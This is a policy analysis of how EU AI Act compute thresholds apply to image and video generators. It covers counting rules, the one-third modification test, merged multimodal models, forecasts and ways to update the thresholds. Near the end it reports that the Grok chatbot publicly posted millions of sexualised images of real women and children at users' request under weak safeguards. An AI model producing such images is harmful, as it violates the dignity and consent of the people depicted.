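The annex to the European Commission's guidelines defines training compute more narrowly for the 10^23 FLOP criterion than for the 10^25 FLOP presumption. To check whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, the provider adds up the cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that helped make the model more capable. For models without systemic risk, and therefore for the 10^23 criterion, the provider counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model".

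The Commission gives examples of what belongs in the cumulative total, and warns that the exclusions may change as technology develops.

| Compute used for | Part of the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes |
| Training older models whose parameters the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
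| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial tests | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developers something | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores outputs | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

The total also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, so a developer can lower its total by publishing the data it generated.

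The memory exemption affects estimates based on chip-hours. A training step normally takes as much work as three forward passes, and recalculating all the intermediate results adds about one more, so up to a quarter of the operations on the chips would not count. Z-Image's developers used this technique. If the estimate of 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for their model includes the repeated work, the regulated total could be as low as 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

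The 30% margin of error applies to the provider's reported figure, and the provider has to document its method and assumptions. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^22 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^23, which is over the lower threshold. In its stricter draft, the AI Office accepted approximations without question only if they changed the result by less than 5%. The draft also had no exemption for the parent model in distillation.

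### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission considers it an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

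The limit is relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. With a fixed limit, a company could exceed it with a modest change to a large model but stay below it when completely retraining a small one. The AI Office had proposed fixed limits of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for those with systemic risk. For an image model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the final rule sets the limit at 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times the proposed limit for ordinary models.

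If the modifier doesn't know the original model's total compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. The original developer's secrecy can therefore lower the limit for others. Someone who modifies an image model with an undisclosed total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the limit at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of what the rule would allow if the total were public.

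A modifier that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full safety duties and has to notify the European Commission. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes all of this as exceptional and expects most fine-tuning to stay below the limit.

The limit applies only to parties other than the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, any later version by the original provider is part of the same model, which dates from the start of its large pre-training run. The compute for all these versions is therefore added together. If customers fine-tune a closed model through the provider's own service, it may be unclear who the modifier is. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the parameters.

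The final text has a gap because the Commission dropped a separate condition that covered it in the AI Office's draft. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to another company's video model, which was trained with 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original, so the one-third test doesn't make the modifier a provider. The original provider has no safety duties either, because it never crossed 10^25. The Commission could still argue that the modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

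### Four generators with disputed totals

Each developer in the next table used less than 10^23 FLOP for its own training. All four generators exceed that level if the other compute that went into them also counts.

| Generator | Developer's own training | Other compute behind it | Everything together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model with a borrowed text encoder | 8 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 to train the encoder | 4.5 × 10^23 |
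| Diffusion model trained on machine-written captions | 8 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^23 to write the captions | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Four-step model distilled from a larger teacher | 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 to train the teacher, 2.7 × 10^22 to run it | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Small fine-tune of Z-Image | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^23 to train Z-Image | 4.5 × 10^23 |

The figure for the borrowed encoder comes from the Commission's sample, which includes a language model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. An older encoder would add less compute. T5-11B, a 2019 Google model of a type that several image generators have used to encode prompts, took 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Using that figure instead would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

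Whether the encoder's training compute counts depends on what "the model" includes. If the model is only the image network, which removes the noise, the encoder's compute doesn't count because it never updated that network's parameters, and the generator stays at 8 × 10^22 FLOP. If the model is everything needed to turn a prompt into a picture, it includes the encoder, so the encoder's training compute counts too. The rule on reused parameters supports the wider reading, but the Commission wrote it for the cumulative total and doesn't mention an encoder that stays fixed. The narrower reading seems more natural to me for engineering reasons, because a developer can replace the encoder and keep much of the image network. A developer that continues training the encoder together with the image network would have a weaker case for leaving out the encoder's compute.

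Captioning the training pictures can take more compute than the image training itself. A 72-billion-parameter model that reads a picture as 1,000 tokens and writes a 150-token caption uses about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP, or 1.7 × 10^23 for a billion pictures. This probably doesn't count towards the 10^23 criterion, because writing captions doesn't directly update the generator's parameters. It does count towards the 10^25 threshold if the captions stay private, but it makes up less than 2% of that total. The Commission mentions only the compute used to generate the data, not the compute used to train the model that generated it. Counting the training of a captioner like Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B would add another 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

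Synthetic video could matter more at the upper threshold. Generating five million private clips with the original Wan model, at 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP each, would add 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to the cumulative total of a model trained on them. With the 88-fold reduction from distillation and sparse attention, the same number of clips would add only 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

In the distillation example, a 20-billion-parameter teacher trains a 5-billion-parameter student. The teacher's training doesn't count, but the teacher must run during the student's training. With two passes per example for guidance, running it takes 2.7 times as much compute as training the student. The Commission doesn't say whether these passes contribute "directly" to the student's updates. Even if they do, the student's total is 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the lower threshold. The helper network in distribution matching looks like an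 auxiliary model, so its training probably doesn't count.

The rules conflict if the student starts from a copy of the teacher's parameters, as few-step models often do. The teacher's training compute then counts because the student reuses its parameters, but is also excluded because the teacher is a parent in distillation. When one company makes both models, the Commission's broad idea of a model's lifecycle suggests that the student is a later version of the teacher. If a company trains a video model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it private and sells only a small distilled version, it would seem to have full safety duties under the lifecycle rule, but the distillation exemption might release it from them.

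The fine-tune is the clearest of the four cases. Eight H100s running for a day at 40% utilisation perform 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.06% of Z-Image's estimated total. To become a provider, the modifier would need about 104,000 chip-hours, which would cost $208,000 at $2 an hour. The Commission doesn't explain how to treat a chain of modifications. If three people in turn each add 20% of the original compute, none of them passes the limit, although together they add 60%.

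### How a language model makes pictures

A native multimodal model can work as an autoregressive generator. The developer adds visual tokens to the model's vocabulary and trains it on sequences that mix words and pictures. When a user asks for a picture, the model produces a start-of-image marker followed by visual tokens. Each prediction can draw on the whole conversation, so the user can ask for "the same tram, but at night" without describing the tram again.

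Other designs keep diffusion. One network predicts the next token when it handles text, and removes noise from all the image tokens together when it handles a picture. Training then minimises a combined loss:

loss = loss_text + λ · loss_image

λ sets how much weight the images get. In either design, text and images update many of the same parameters, so the developer can't count the image model's compute separately from the language model's.

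Because every token passes through the large network, the image training takes more compute than it would in a small generator. Take an invented model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion text tokens and 1 trillion image tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (30 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for text
6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for images

Images take 3% of the total, and the model would be far above 10^25 FLOP even without them. A separate 10-billion-parameter generator could train on the same trillion image tokens with 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the lower threshold as well.

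OpenAI's GPT-4o is probably a real example. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If image training used as much compute as the highest estimate for Qwen-Image-2.0, 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, it would account for 9% of that total. Epoch AI inferred the total from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An overestimate of that size would still leave GPT-4o above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate were five times too high, which is at the edge of the 90% range in Epoch AI's test of the method, the true figure would be 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

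OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and made its image generation available to ChatGPT users the following year. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the addition didn't create a new model, and the compute used for any extra training counts toward GPT-4o's total.

### Which generators have merged

Google has gone furthest in moving image and video generation into its language models. It presented its image generator Nano Banana as a Gemini model in August 2025 and released a Pro version that November. Nano Banana 2 followed in February 2026 (Raisinghani, 2026). A cheaper version, Nano Banana 2 Lite, runs on the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*.

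Google is doing the same with video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* describes a transformer trained on text, images, audio and video that generates video with sound. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, a later version produces video and text in a single model, but it can only take pictures as input, not produce them. The merger is therefore incomplete even at Google, which still uses different Gemini models for pictures and video, though its *Introducing Gemini Omni* promises image and audio output later. The video platform Artlist, in its own *Gemini Omni Flash*, calls the model the replacement for Veo, Google's separate video generator, but this is a reseller's description.

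Several large Chinese companies still offer separate generators, although they have language models they could merge them with. ByteDance trained its language model Doubao-pro with about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and sells Seedance as a video model. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max with about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but two months after releasing it, the company released Z-Image, which took about 1/33 as much compute. Tencent's approach is between separate and merged models, since it built HunyuanImage 3.0 on one of its language models.

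Smaller companies also still make separate generators, such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 and the video model MiniMax-H3. OpenAI merged image generation into GPT-4o but dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT.

The compute needed to run a model gives companies a reason to keep generators separate. The hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model would need about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP to predict the 4,096 tokens of one picture. That is half as much as FLUX.1 uses with 28 steps, but almost four times as much as a four-step version of FLUX.1 would use.

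| Generator | Relation to a language model | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Same model | Above | Probably above |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Runs on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Almost certainly above | Unknown |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Native multimodal model | Almost certainly above | Unknown |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Built on a language model | Almost certainly above if the language model counts | Unknown |
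| FLUX.2 | Separate, with a borrowed text encoder | Probably above | Probably below |
| Z-Image | Separate | Above | Far below |
| Seedance | Sold separately | Probably above | Probably below |

The 10^23 criterion means little in practice for a merged generator, because even a language model with 1.7 billion parameters can exceed it. Whether the 10^25 presumption applies depends on which language model the generator is part of. GPT-4o's image generator falls under the safety duties if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small, low-cost model, and Google hasn't published its parameter count. If Google distilled it from a larger Gemini model, the larger model's training may not count, and Nano Banana 2 Lite could be below 10^25 even though it is part of a leading company's language model family.

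For a separate generator, the 10^23 FLOP criterion determines whether its developer has any duties as a provider. Uncertainty about whether to count the compute used to train encoders matters most for models just below that threshold. The 10^25 FLOP presumption matters mainly for the largest video models.

When a chatbot passes image requests to a separate image model, the two models share no parameters, and the guidelines include no instruction to add their compute totals together. A company whose language model is above 10^25 FLOP can therefore keep its image generator outside the safety duties by leaving it separate, even if customers always use the two together.

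## How long a fixed threshold lasts, and how it can be updated

The largest image and video models passed the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold years ago. For image models, the 10^25 FLOP threshold could last anywhere from a few more months to more than a decade, depending mainly on how fast developers enlarge their training runs. According to one forecast, the total number of AI models above 10^25 FLOP will more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, but most of the proposed remedies suit language models better than image or video generators.

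### From growth rates to dates

If a class of models takes C FLOP to train today and that amount grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a threshold T after:

years = log(T / C) / log(g)

Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP takes 1.7 years at fourfold growth and 3.3 years at twofold growth. Without growth, it never happens.

The table applies the formula to image and video models. The two small models are hypothetical, though the small image model takes about as much compute as Yandex's Switti. The leading image model is Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0, with compute set at the middle of its estimated range. For video, the table uses Meta's Movie Gen, with both of Epoch AI's compute totals (9 × 10^24 stands for "slightly under 10^25").

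| Model | Starting point | Threshold | No growth | Twofold growth | Fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image model | 2 × 10^22 FLOP, December 2026 | 10^23 | Never | April 2029 | February 2028 |
| Small video model | 5 × 10^22 FLOP, December 2026 | 10^23 | Never | December 2027 | June 2027 |
| Leading image model | 2 × 10^24 FLOP, May 2026 | 10^25 | Never | September 2028 | July 2027 |
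| Leading video model, lower figure | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, October 2024 | 10^25 | Never | June 2027 | February 2026 |
| Leading video model, higher figure | 9 × 10^24 FLOP, October 2024 | 10^25 | Never | December 2024 | November 2024 |

The public totals for image models are consistent with slower growth than the rates in either of the last two columns. The leading image model would reach 10^25 FLOP in 2030 if compute grew 1.5-fold a year, or in 2035 if it grew 1.2-fold a year.

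An error in the estimate of current compute matters more when growth is slow. If the true total is twice the estimate, a model reaches the threshold six months earlier if compute grows fourfold a year, a year earlier if it grows twofold and almost four years earlier if it grows 1.2-fold. The estimate for Qwen-Image-2.0 ranges from 1.2 to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so even if we knew that compute was doubling every year, the threshold could be reached at any time between December 2027 and mid-2029.

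The formula is also based on smooth growth, but a developer releases a new model perhaps once a year and can increase compute sharply between versions. Alibaba or Tencent could pay for 10^25 FLOP of chip time now if they thought the model's output would sell.

### When smaller models catch up

Better methods let later models match an earlier one with less compute. If the compute needed for a given quality falls by a factor of a each year, it drops from Q to T after log(Q / T) / log(a) years. At a = 3, a quality that first took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^24 after 2.1 years and 10^23 after 4.2.

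Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts existing estimates of this gain at 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. These estimates come mostly from language models. *The Closing Window* cites estimates as high as 60-fold.

The comparison by Ge and colleagues at Adobe gives a rough estimate of yearly efficiency gains for visual models. Their summer 2026 recipe needed 6.8 times less compute than the design of Alibaba's Wan, which came out about 16 months earlier. That is roughly a fourfold gain per year, or just over twofold without the better training settings. Both rates fall within Epoch AI's range. However, the runs were small, and the comparison leaves out any gains from better data.

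If Movie Gen took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could match it with less than 10^23 FLOP from about April 2027. The date would be June 2026 if the yearly factor were 5.3, and mid-2029 if it were 1.8.

### Forecasts for all AI models

Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast starts with the total compute that companies would use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two others. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips in use for AI gave 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the lower rate three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective.

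They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes as in earlier years, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest model's share has varied a lot between years, so they let it range mostly between 5% and 50% and ran the calculation 1,000 times. The table gives the median, with the 90% interval in brackets.

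| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year-end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year-end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two counts grow faster every year, but the last one barely changes. In a rough calculation, if the largest model takes about 16% of the year's training compute and the average model within a factor of ten of it takes 39% as much, that average model uses about 6% of the total. If all the models in this range together use 90% of the total, there are about 15 of them. The calculation doesn't depend on the growth rate, so the count stays the same as long as companies keep dividing their compute in the same way.

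Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this is weaker evidence than a test on data not used for fitting.

Epoch AI published its own forecast a month later, with a tool that lets readers change the assumptions. The forecast starts with the compute used in the largest training run, which depends on how much a company invests in chips, how much computing speed each dollar buys and how long training lasts. In the median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year. The number of notable models released each year grows by 18%, and the tool distributes them across sizes in the same proportions as in the past.

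The median scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. In a conservative scenario, investment levels off and only 61 models pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030. In an aggressive scenario, the largest computing cluster costs $1 trillion and 528 models pass the threshold by 2030. The median forecast is close to Kumar and Manning's for the end of 2026 but well above theirs a year later. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement for 2026 is not independent confirmation.

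Both forecasts are of little use for the 10^23 threshold, which matters most for image models, because the database is missing many small models. A model usually gets in because it is widely used, highly cited, expensive or the best at something. When Epoch AI made its forecast, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable.

Kumar and Manning also thought it unclear whether the AI Act covered image and video generators such as Sora and Imagen. Three months later, the Commission's guidelines named both, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025). A video model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore belongs in the count unless its developer can show that it isn't general-purpose.

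### How the forecasts compare with late 2026

Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI estimate that there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP by April 2025. Epoch AI later raised its count to 33. A reliable count for late 2026 would be hard to make because many models have no compute figure. Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database lack one, and that many of those are the newest leading models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold soon, which is consistent with the forecast of 51 to 119 by the end of the year but doesn't test it closely.

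The largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, with an interval of zero to five. No model is known to have passed that level, so the outcome is at the bottom of the interval unless a company has kept a larger run secret.

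The largest known total has also grown more slowly than Epoch AI's median scenario assumed. It grew about 2.9-fold a year from Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 to GPT-6 Astra, but only 1.7-fold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025 to GPT-6 Astra.

Data on chips support the same conclusion. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity differs from the compute companies actually use, but if total use grew 3.3-fold rather than 4.1-fold a year from 2024 to 2028, it would end up less than half as large. The upper end of Kumar and Manning's range, 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, therefore looks less likely than it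 did in 2025.

Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list were video generators and none was an image generator. If video keeps the same share, Kumar and Manning's median of 165 models by the end of 2028 would include about 15 video generators. This figure is rough, because the decisions to list the three video generators were speculative and OpenAI has since left the video market.

Even under the lower forecasts, the EU would have a heavy workload. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At the median forecast, there would be about two models per staff member at the end of 2026 and between four and five by the end of 2028. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu,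 a website about the Act. One provider can have several models, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but hundreds of models would be far more than the drafters expected.

### Raising the figure

The simplest update is to raise the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends 10^26 FLOP. It argues that a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 already catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The number of models above a threshold is hard to predict. The study's estimates for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

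If the threshold were raised tenfold, it would need raising again after about two years. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 23 models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and 24 are above 10^26 at the end of 2026. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and setting it each time to allow for the growth expected before the next review. At fourfold annual growth, the threshold would double every six months. They also want the regulator to publish the range it expects for later thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and developers need to plan ahead.

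A threshold of 10^26 would be much like an exemption for separate image and video generators. The leading image model in the table would not reach it until March 2029 at fourfold growth, or early 2032 at twofold growth. Sora and the two Veo models would probably fall below it too, since the case for placing them above even 10^25 is weak. The Commission could accept this if its aim is to supervise the most capable AI of any kind, but it would then need another way to regulate a video model that caused serious harm.

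Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold instead. Erben and colleagues regard this as a last resort because a lower threshold would cover many old models. At the end of 2023, for example, Epoch AI's database had 4 models above 10^25 FLOP but 19 above 10^24. A general threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover Qwen-Image-2.0 and Movie Gen, along with many outdated language models.

### Thresholds that follow the largest model

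A frontier-relative threshold rises without anyone having to agree on a new number. The regulator could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest, it would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, which a unit of 36 people might evaluate properly.

A threshold tied to the largest model could change during a developer's training run. Kumar and Manning describe a version that reduces this problem, in which the regulator sets the threshold from the largest model at the start of a three-month period and keeps it fixed until the period ends. Erben and colleagues also worry that a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to publish its compute totals. If one company announced a run ten times larger than any before, the threshold would rise tenfold and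 most competitors would drop below it. Erben and colleagues suggest that following the overall trend of leading models would be more robust than following a single run.

The rule has a bigger flaw for image models. GPT-6 Astra took about 470 times as much compute as the estimate for Qwen-Image-2.0, so the image model would need 47 times its present compute to reach the line. It can only catch up if it grows faster than the line does:

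years = log(line / C) / log(growth of C / growth of the line)

If the compute used for image models grew fourfold a year and the compute used for the largest language models grew threefold, image models would take more than 13 years to catch up. They would never catch up if both grew at the same rate.

The regulator could instead compare visual models with the largest visual model, but outsiders don't know how much compute that model took. If it is Veo 3, and Veo 3 took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Qwen-Image-2.0 would probably be above it. If Veo 3 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Qwen-Image-2.0 would be below it. The AI Office can demand the figure from Google, but other companies couldn't calculate the threshold unless the Office published that figure.

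### Thresholds in effective compute

Effective compute adjusts the training total for better methods. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, a model trained t years after a chosen base year has:

effective compute = C × a^t

If training efficiency triples each year, 10^24 FLOP in 2029 will achieve as much as 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. A threshold fixed in effective compute therefore falls each year in ordinary FLOP, so it keeps covering models of the same capability even as they take less compute to train.

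The next table shows how differently the rules treat the same image model. It assumes that each year the model's training compute doubles, the largest language model's training compute quadruples, and efficiency triples.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading image model | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
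| A tenth of the largest model | 9.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 6.0 × 10^27 |
| Fixed in effective compute | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The fixed threshold covers the image model by 2029, the effective-compute threshold covers it by 2027, and the frontier-relative threshold never does. The effective-compute threshold (the last row) would also soon cover models like Z-Image, because holding capability constant means covering more models every year.

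Updating the threshold requires a measurement of a, and the published range of 1.8 to 5.3 is too wide for a legal rule. After three years, a rate of 1.8 gives a threshold of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while a rate of 5.3 gives 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues say that experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive, and suggest that regulators set aside money for smaller, targeted ones.

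Image models are relatively inexpensive to test. Each run in Ge and colleagues' comparison used at most 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about 350 H100 hours, or $700 to $1,600 of chip time. A regulator could easily afford to repeat such tests every year, but it would have to assume that compute savings in small runs carry over to large ones.

Choosing a measure of quality is harder. Diffusion models with different autoencoders remove noise from different latents, so their losses are not directly comparable. An efficiency gain measured with one quality score may not appear with another, and developers would have good reason to argue about which score the law should use.

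### A separate threshold for images and video

A government could set a separate threshold for visual models, as President Biden's order did for biological models. Visual models would have to meet Heim and Koessler's two conditions: compute must be reliably linked to capability and risk, and the number of developers above the threshold must be manageable.

Image and video models partly meet the first condition. Their loss falls predictably with compute, but each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by only 2% to 3%, and quality is not the same as risk. Whether they meet the second condition depends on where the threshold is set. Any company with modest funding can train a model with more than 10^23 FLOP. The known candidates for a 10^24 threshold are Qwen-Image-2.0, Movie Gen and the closed video models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25. A regulator could handle that many, but the group might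 grow quickly. A model like Z-Image would reach 10^24 by early 2027 even if its developer only doubled the training compute each year.

Native multimodal models are a problem for this approach. GPT-4o's compute for images is mixed with its compute for text, so a regulator would have to either count all of the model's compute or accept the developer's estimate of the image share. Counting all of it would make the separate threshold meaningless, because nearly every large language model that can generate images would exceed it.

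A separate number for each type of output would also move the Act further from the technological neutrality that CERRE wants to restore.

### Designation by capability

The Commission can also designate a model without relying on its compute. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from several benchmarks into a single measure of capability, using a statistical technique that finds the main pattern in how models' results differ. The regulator then picks a reference model, and any model that scores high enough relative to it counts as having high-impact capabilities.

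The study's examples of suitable tests are MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A model that only generates images or video can't answer the questions on these tests, so this method can't measure its capability, however good it is.

An equivalent for visual models would need tests that developers and regulators both accept. Epoch AI notes that, without such tests, Google used human preference ratings to compare Veo 2 with its competitors. Regulators could use such ratings as a relative test, for example by designating the five highest-ranked video models. But this would designate five models even in a year when none could do anything new, and the ranking would depend on the prompts used and the raters' tastes. Automatic scores aren't more reliable either. On VBench, for example, a heavily compressed version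 of Wan scored higher than the original.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Commission's research centre, proposes combining a capability test with tests of potential harm. This could suit image and video models better, because a regulator can test directly whether a model will make a fake picture of a politician. But the study describes safety benchmarks as still in development.

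The number of users may be the most practical criterion for visual models, because regulators can apply it without agreeing on what makes a good picture. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes it for all general-purpose models. A company that runs its own service knows how many people use it. The users of a model that anyone can download are much harder to count, and a model with few downloads may still be used in a popular app.

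### The EU's slow review

The Act's drafters expected the 10^25 figure to go out of date. Article 51(3), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure, but better hardware makes large runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise it.

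The Commission makes such a change through a delegated act, which it writes itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, it increases by about 40% in three months and doubles in six, so the new threshold should allow for that growth.

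In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would tell member states about its plans at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September. The Commission wanted to keep the change separate from the broader effort to simplify the EU's digital rules. That made sense, since a delegated act would be quicker than reopening the Act.

In early 2026, an internal Commission note still listed the review among the year's priorities, behind the procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026. The threshold is probably the more urgent issue for language models, but the criteria matter more for image and video models, because none of the changes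 to the threshold under discussion would help the Commission decide which of these models are dangerous.

In April 2026, four months before enforcement, the Commission had made no commitment. Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies. Changing the threshold that late would have spared some developers work they had already begun, but keeping it meant that enforcement would start with a threshold based on the AI of 2023.

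The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), but there is no clear sign that the amendments or a delegated act changed the 10^25 figure. Uuk lists enforcement, cybersecurity and recent advances in AI among the topics the AI Office covered when it reported to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November, but does not list the threshold. The figure probably still stood in early December 2026, more than a year after the Commission had planned to brief governments on changing it.

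## Whether compute tracks the harm that images and videos do

People can do most of the harm they do with generated images and videos using small models. The EU and California have therefore written several rules with no compute test. One is an EU ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Compute thresholds are more useful for copyright, and for video models that can do something no earlier model could.

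Critics who consider compute the wrong measure have mostly argued from other kinds of AI. Van der Geest uses the Dutch benefits algorithm and a hypothetical language model that screens asylum applications. Neither generates images or videos, so her argument needs to be tested against the harms of systems that do.

### Sexual images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of real women and children by removing clothes, adding bikinis or changing poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that it shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which took nine days according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering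 Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 Grok images and found that 65% were sexualised, which would be about 3 million of the 4.6 million that Grok made. The count doesn't show how many of the people pictured were real or had agreed.

The cost of computing would not have deterred anyone. If each picture took as much compute as one from FLUX.1, all 4.6 million took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 9,900 H100 hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $20,000 at $2 an hour.

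The case also doesn't show that the harm required a large model. Grok's language model is one of the largest ever trained, but there is no public compute figure for its image generator. Grok stood out because anyone on X could use it in public and its safeguards were weak. An article linked from The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that X later blocked Grok from undressing real people. X could do this without training a smaller model.

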